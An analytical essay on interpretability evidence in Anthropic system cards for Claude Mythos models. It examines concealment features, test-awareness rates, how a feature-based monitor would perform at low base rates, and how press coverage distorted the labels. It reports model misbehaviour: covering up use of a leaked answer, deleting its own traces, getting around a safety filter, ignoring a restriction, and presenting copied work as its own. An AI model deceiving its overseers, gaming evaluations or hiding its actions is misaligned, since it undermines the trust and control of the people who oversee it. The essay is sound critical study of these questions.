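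Another result should make readers wary of judging features by how alarming their labels sound. Anthropic collected real sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, cut each one off just before the action, and let the model continue under different kinds of steering. Strengthening the "peaceful" and "relaxed" directions made destructive actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less, while strengthening frustration or paranoia made them less common. Someone choosing which directions to monitor for danger would probably have included paranoia and omitted "peaceful".

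### A literal reflection of the text?

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic interprets similar features much more cautiously. The section on model welfare, which considers whether Claude has interests that matter morally, reports that features labelled "fake smiles" and "hidden struggle" were sometimes active when the model answered questions about its own situation. Anthropic checked where in the answers these features were active and found that the model was writing about not wanting to perform emotions it didn't feel. It concludes that the features "do not obviously indicate anything beyond a literal reflection of the text context".

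The same reading fits the cover-up of the leaked answer almost perfectly. According to the white-box section, the model submitted the leaked value after all, and wrote in its reasoning that its stated margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". A feature for avoiding suspicion should be active on that sentence no matter who wrote it, and the sentence is much better evidence of the motive than the feature is.

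The case of the edited files is less clear. The model left a comment saying that its clean-up would keep later comparisons of the files tidy, which Anthropic accepts is "technically a plausible justification". The "strategic manipulation" feature was active during the clean-up, so it wasn't responding to the reason given in the comment. But the model had earlier called its own plan "sneaky", and activations carry information from earlier text. Code that removes its own traces also looks like malware, and the model has presumably read many examples of malware. The feature could therefore reflect what the code was like rather than any view the model had of its own conduct.

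The narrow version of the literal reading fails in the episode with the safety filter, because the text didn't mention concealment. The secrecy features must have been responding to what the model was doing or planning. This supports Anthropic's interpretation, since it suggests that the features represent a kind of action and not just a set of words. Anthropic also concluded that, in this episode, the model saw nothing wrong with the action.

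So the features probably do represent something like "this is what hiding things looks like". To find out whether they also show that the model recognises its own deception, researchers could compare three cases:

1. The model covers its tracks without permission.
2. A user openly asks for code that removes itself after running, and the model writes it.
3. The model reads a transcript in which some other program covers its tracks.

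If the concealment features are equally active in all three, they represent the kind of action. If they are much more active in the first, they are more likely to represent awareness.

### What the other methods add

The English texts came from an activation verbaliser, the half of a natural language autoencoder that writes them. They support Anthropic's account more directly than the features do. One text for the edited files read "cleanup to avoid detection", and others for the leaked answer described a wish to avoid making it look as though the model had known the true value.

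This support deserves some credit because the verbaliser has no fixed list of labels and nobody had to choose a "concealment" feature for it. Anthropic treats a concept's repeated appearance in the texts as solid evidence only that the concept is "represented" in the activations, which does not establish that the model is aware of it.

The verbaliser and the SAE also do not provide independent evidence, because both work from the same model's activations. If self-deleting code produces activations resembling those for malware, both methods will indicate something sinister. The model's actions and written reasoning are more independent evidence, and in two of the three cover-ups they already make concealment likely. The internal evidence would be most valuable when the model's written reasoning shows no sign of concealment, but in those cases there is less other evidence to support it.

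### Where the 29% comes from

The most widely repeated number from the card is that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts. This figure has nothing to do with the concealment features, or with the SAE. Anthropic got it from the verbaliser, as follows:

1. An automated auditor held simulated conversations with the model, many of them about ethical or dangerous situations.
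2. Anthropic removed the conversations whose set-up openly mentioned testing or monitoring.
3. It ran the verbaliser at the mark that opens each of the model's turns, where the model often stores information about its coming reply.
4. A grader looked for signs of suspicion in the resulting texts, such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

In 83.0% of the model's turns, there was no sign of suspicion, spoken or unspoken. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed suspicion in some form, usually unspoken. Anthropic also counted by "conversation branch", which is one continuous conversation from the model's point of view. Of these branches, 71.3% showed no unspoken suspicion, and the remaining 28.7% is evidently the source of the 29%. An audit can contain several branches, and most whole audits showed some suspicion, though Anthropic thinks this may be partly because some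 ended with an open discussion of the test.

The same evidence therefore gives a rate of 7.6%, 29% or more than half, depending on the unit counted. Longer units have more chances to include a positive. If 7.6% of turns are positive and a branch has four independent turns, about 27% of branches (1 − 0.924⁴) will have at least one positive turn.

Anthropic tested this finding much more thoroughly than the concealment labels. As a control, it ran the verbaliser on 465 ordinary coding sessions, about 2,700 turns in total, and found unspoken suspicion in seven turns. Those turns came from at most seven sessions, or 1.5%, compared with 29% of test conversations. Anthropic cautions that false positives could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes. A separate probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser.

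Anthropic also steered an early version of the model against three directions related to tests and monitoring. It compared the results with steering along unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the test-related directions moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. Deception rose slightly, but no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The unrelated directions had smaller or insignificant effects. A similar experiment on the concealment features would fill the largest gap in the table.

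### What an active feature tells a monitor

Suppose a developer used a concealment feature as an alarm. The alarm's value would depend on how rare concealment is as well as how accurately the feature detects it. As an invented example, suppose 1 episode in 1,000 involves concealment, and the feature is active in 80% of those episodes and 2% of the rest. In 100,000 episodes, the feature would be active in 80 of the 100 that involve concealment and in 1,998 of the other 99,900. So when the feature is active, the chance of concealment is 80 / 2,078, or about 4%.

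If the feature were active on only 0.1% of the rest, there would be about 100 false alarms and the chance would rise to 44%. Cutting false alarms helps far more than catching the last 20% of cases, which would raise the chance only from 4% to about 5%.

| How common concealment is | Share of other episodes on which the feature is active | Chance of concealment when it is active |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 4% |
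| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 44% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 0.08% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The fourth row is closest to the card. With a limit at the 99th percentile, each feature raises an alarm on about 1% of ordinary transcripts, and searching several features raises more. Anthropic puts the cover-ups at less than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing, or fewer than 1 in 100,000. On those figures, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be a real cover-up, though the rate in training may have been higher. Anthropic didn't treat alarms as findings. It sorted and read the transcripts afterwards, and at these rates that review would have had to rule out almost every alarm.

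The calculation is different for the cover-ups, because the transcripts already show what the model did. The features are supposed to show that the model knew it was deceiving someone. Suppose that, before looking inside the model, someone puts the chance that it knew at 50%. If the feature is active in 80% of aware cover-ups and in 60% of unaware ones, because the code looks the same in both, finding it active raises that chance to only 57%. If it is active in just 10% of unaware ones, the chance rises to 89%. Comparing the feature's strength in cover-ups with its strength on code that a user openly asked for would help show which of these two rates is closer to the truth.

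### How the labels travelled

The labels soon reached people who would never see a feature's top-activating examples. *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes representations of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" as "lighting up", and reports that interpretability techniques suggest the model "knew exactly what it was doing". The article keeps the original "suggest" but adds the word "exactly".

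One label changed in stages from a description of some text passages into a story about a guilty conscience. Because of a bug in a training exercise, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this. Anthropic refers to the model ignoring a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". Transformer then writes that the model went ahead with an action "it perceived as shameful", and blames a forgetful user for the missing tool.

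In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology match the card's findings to a list of warning signs for policymakers. In the text, they say only that Anthropic's tools surfaced features related to concealment. In their table, they list the cover-ups and the active features as an indicator of "Deception/ Self-Preserving Behavior" and "a clear sign" that harmful acts and awareness of their impropriety can occur together. They added self-preservation themselves. Anthropic thinks the model was trying to finish its users' tasks by unwanted means.

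TechRadar's *Anthropic detects 'strategic manipulation' features in Claude Mythos* retells a thread on X by Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey. The article reports the model's innocent explanation for its clean-up and Lindsey's view that it was plausible. It also makes Anthropic's assessment of the final version sound more reassuring than it was. Anthropic says that version is greatly improved but that these tendencies "do not appear to be completely absent", whereas TechRadar says there is "no reason for concern" about it.

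In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger thezvi summarises the finding most briefly, saying that when the model does shady things, "its shady features activate". The joke is a fair summary of the response claim and shows why that claim is less impressive on reflection. The same post reverses the meaning of the 29% figure by saying that the model "lets it be known" that it suspects a test, but later reports it correctly. It also applies the percentages for turns to whole transcripts, and TechRadar similarly reports 7.6% of turns as 7.6% of "interactions".

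| Does the account mention that... | Transformer | Verma and Tkeshelashvili | TechRadar | thezvi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the worst cases involved early versions? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| cover-ups were very rare? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic found no hidden goal behind them? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| the interpretability tools can be wrong? | No | No | No | In general terms |
| secrecy features can be active when the model treats its action as legitimate? | No | No | No | No |

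Journalists preserved qualifications about the events much better than qualifications about the labels. This isn't mainly their fault, because the statement that early versions "were aware" is in the card's opening summary of its alignment findings, while the doubts are some sixty pages later, where anyone who relied on the summary would miss them.

### Later system cards

Anthropic changed its methods within two months. For its June *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, researchers monitored training with probes and used natural language autoencoders to investigate what the probes flagged. The warning about the autoencoders' English texts is stronger than in April. Anthropic writes that the texts alone show that the model associates its situation with a concept, but do not establish that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. The same warning would have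 been useful beside the concealment features.

Anthropic also studied whether an early version of the model was thinking about how a grader would score its work. The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript, distinguished passive belief that a grader existed from attempts to exploit one, and checked the results with probes. Steering against awareness of graders made the model less likely to advertise its good conduct, for example by announcing that it had followed instructions. The researchers also tried to measure this awareness with SAEs but couldn't. They suspect that the SAEs lacked the right features or that their procedure for interpreting features was inadequate.

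One of the June examples shows why labels in general should be read with caution. A probe labelled "feeling bored" unexpectedly flagged a transcript in which the model had copied from a reference solution and presented the work as its own engineering. The probe was useful for finding the transcript, but it would have been strange to conclude from it that the model was bored.

The June card's executive summary still omits the caution found in the detailed section. It says that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive", without any of the caution in the section describing those analyses. When Anthropic later raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, it cited newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which are evidence about what models had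 done.
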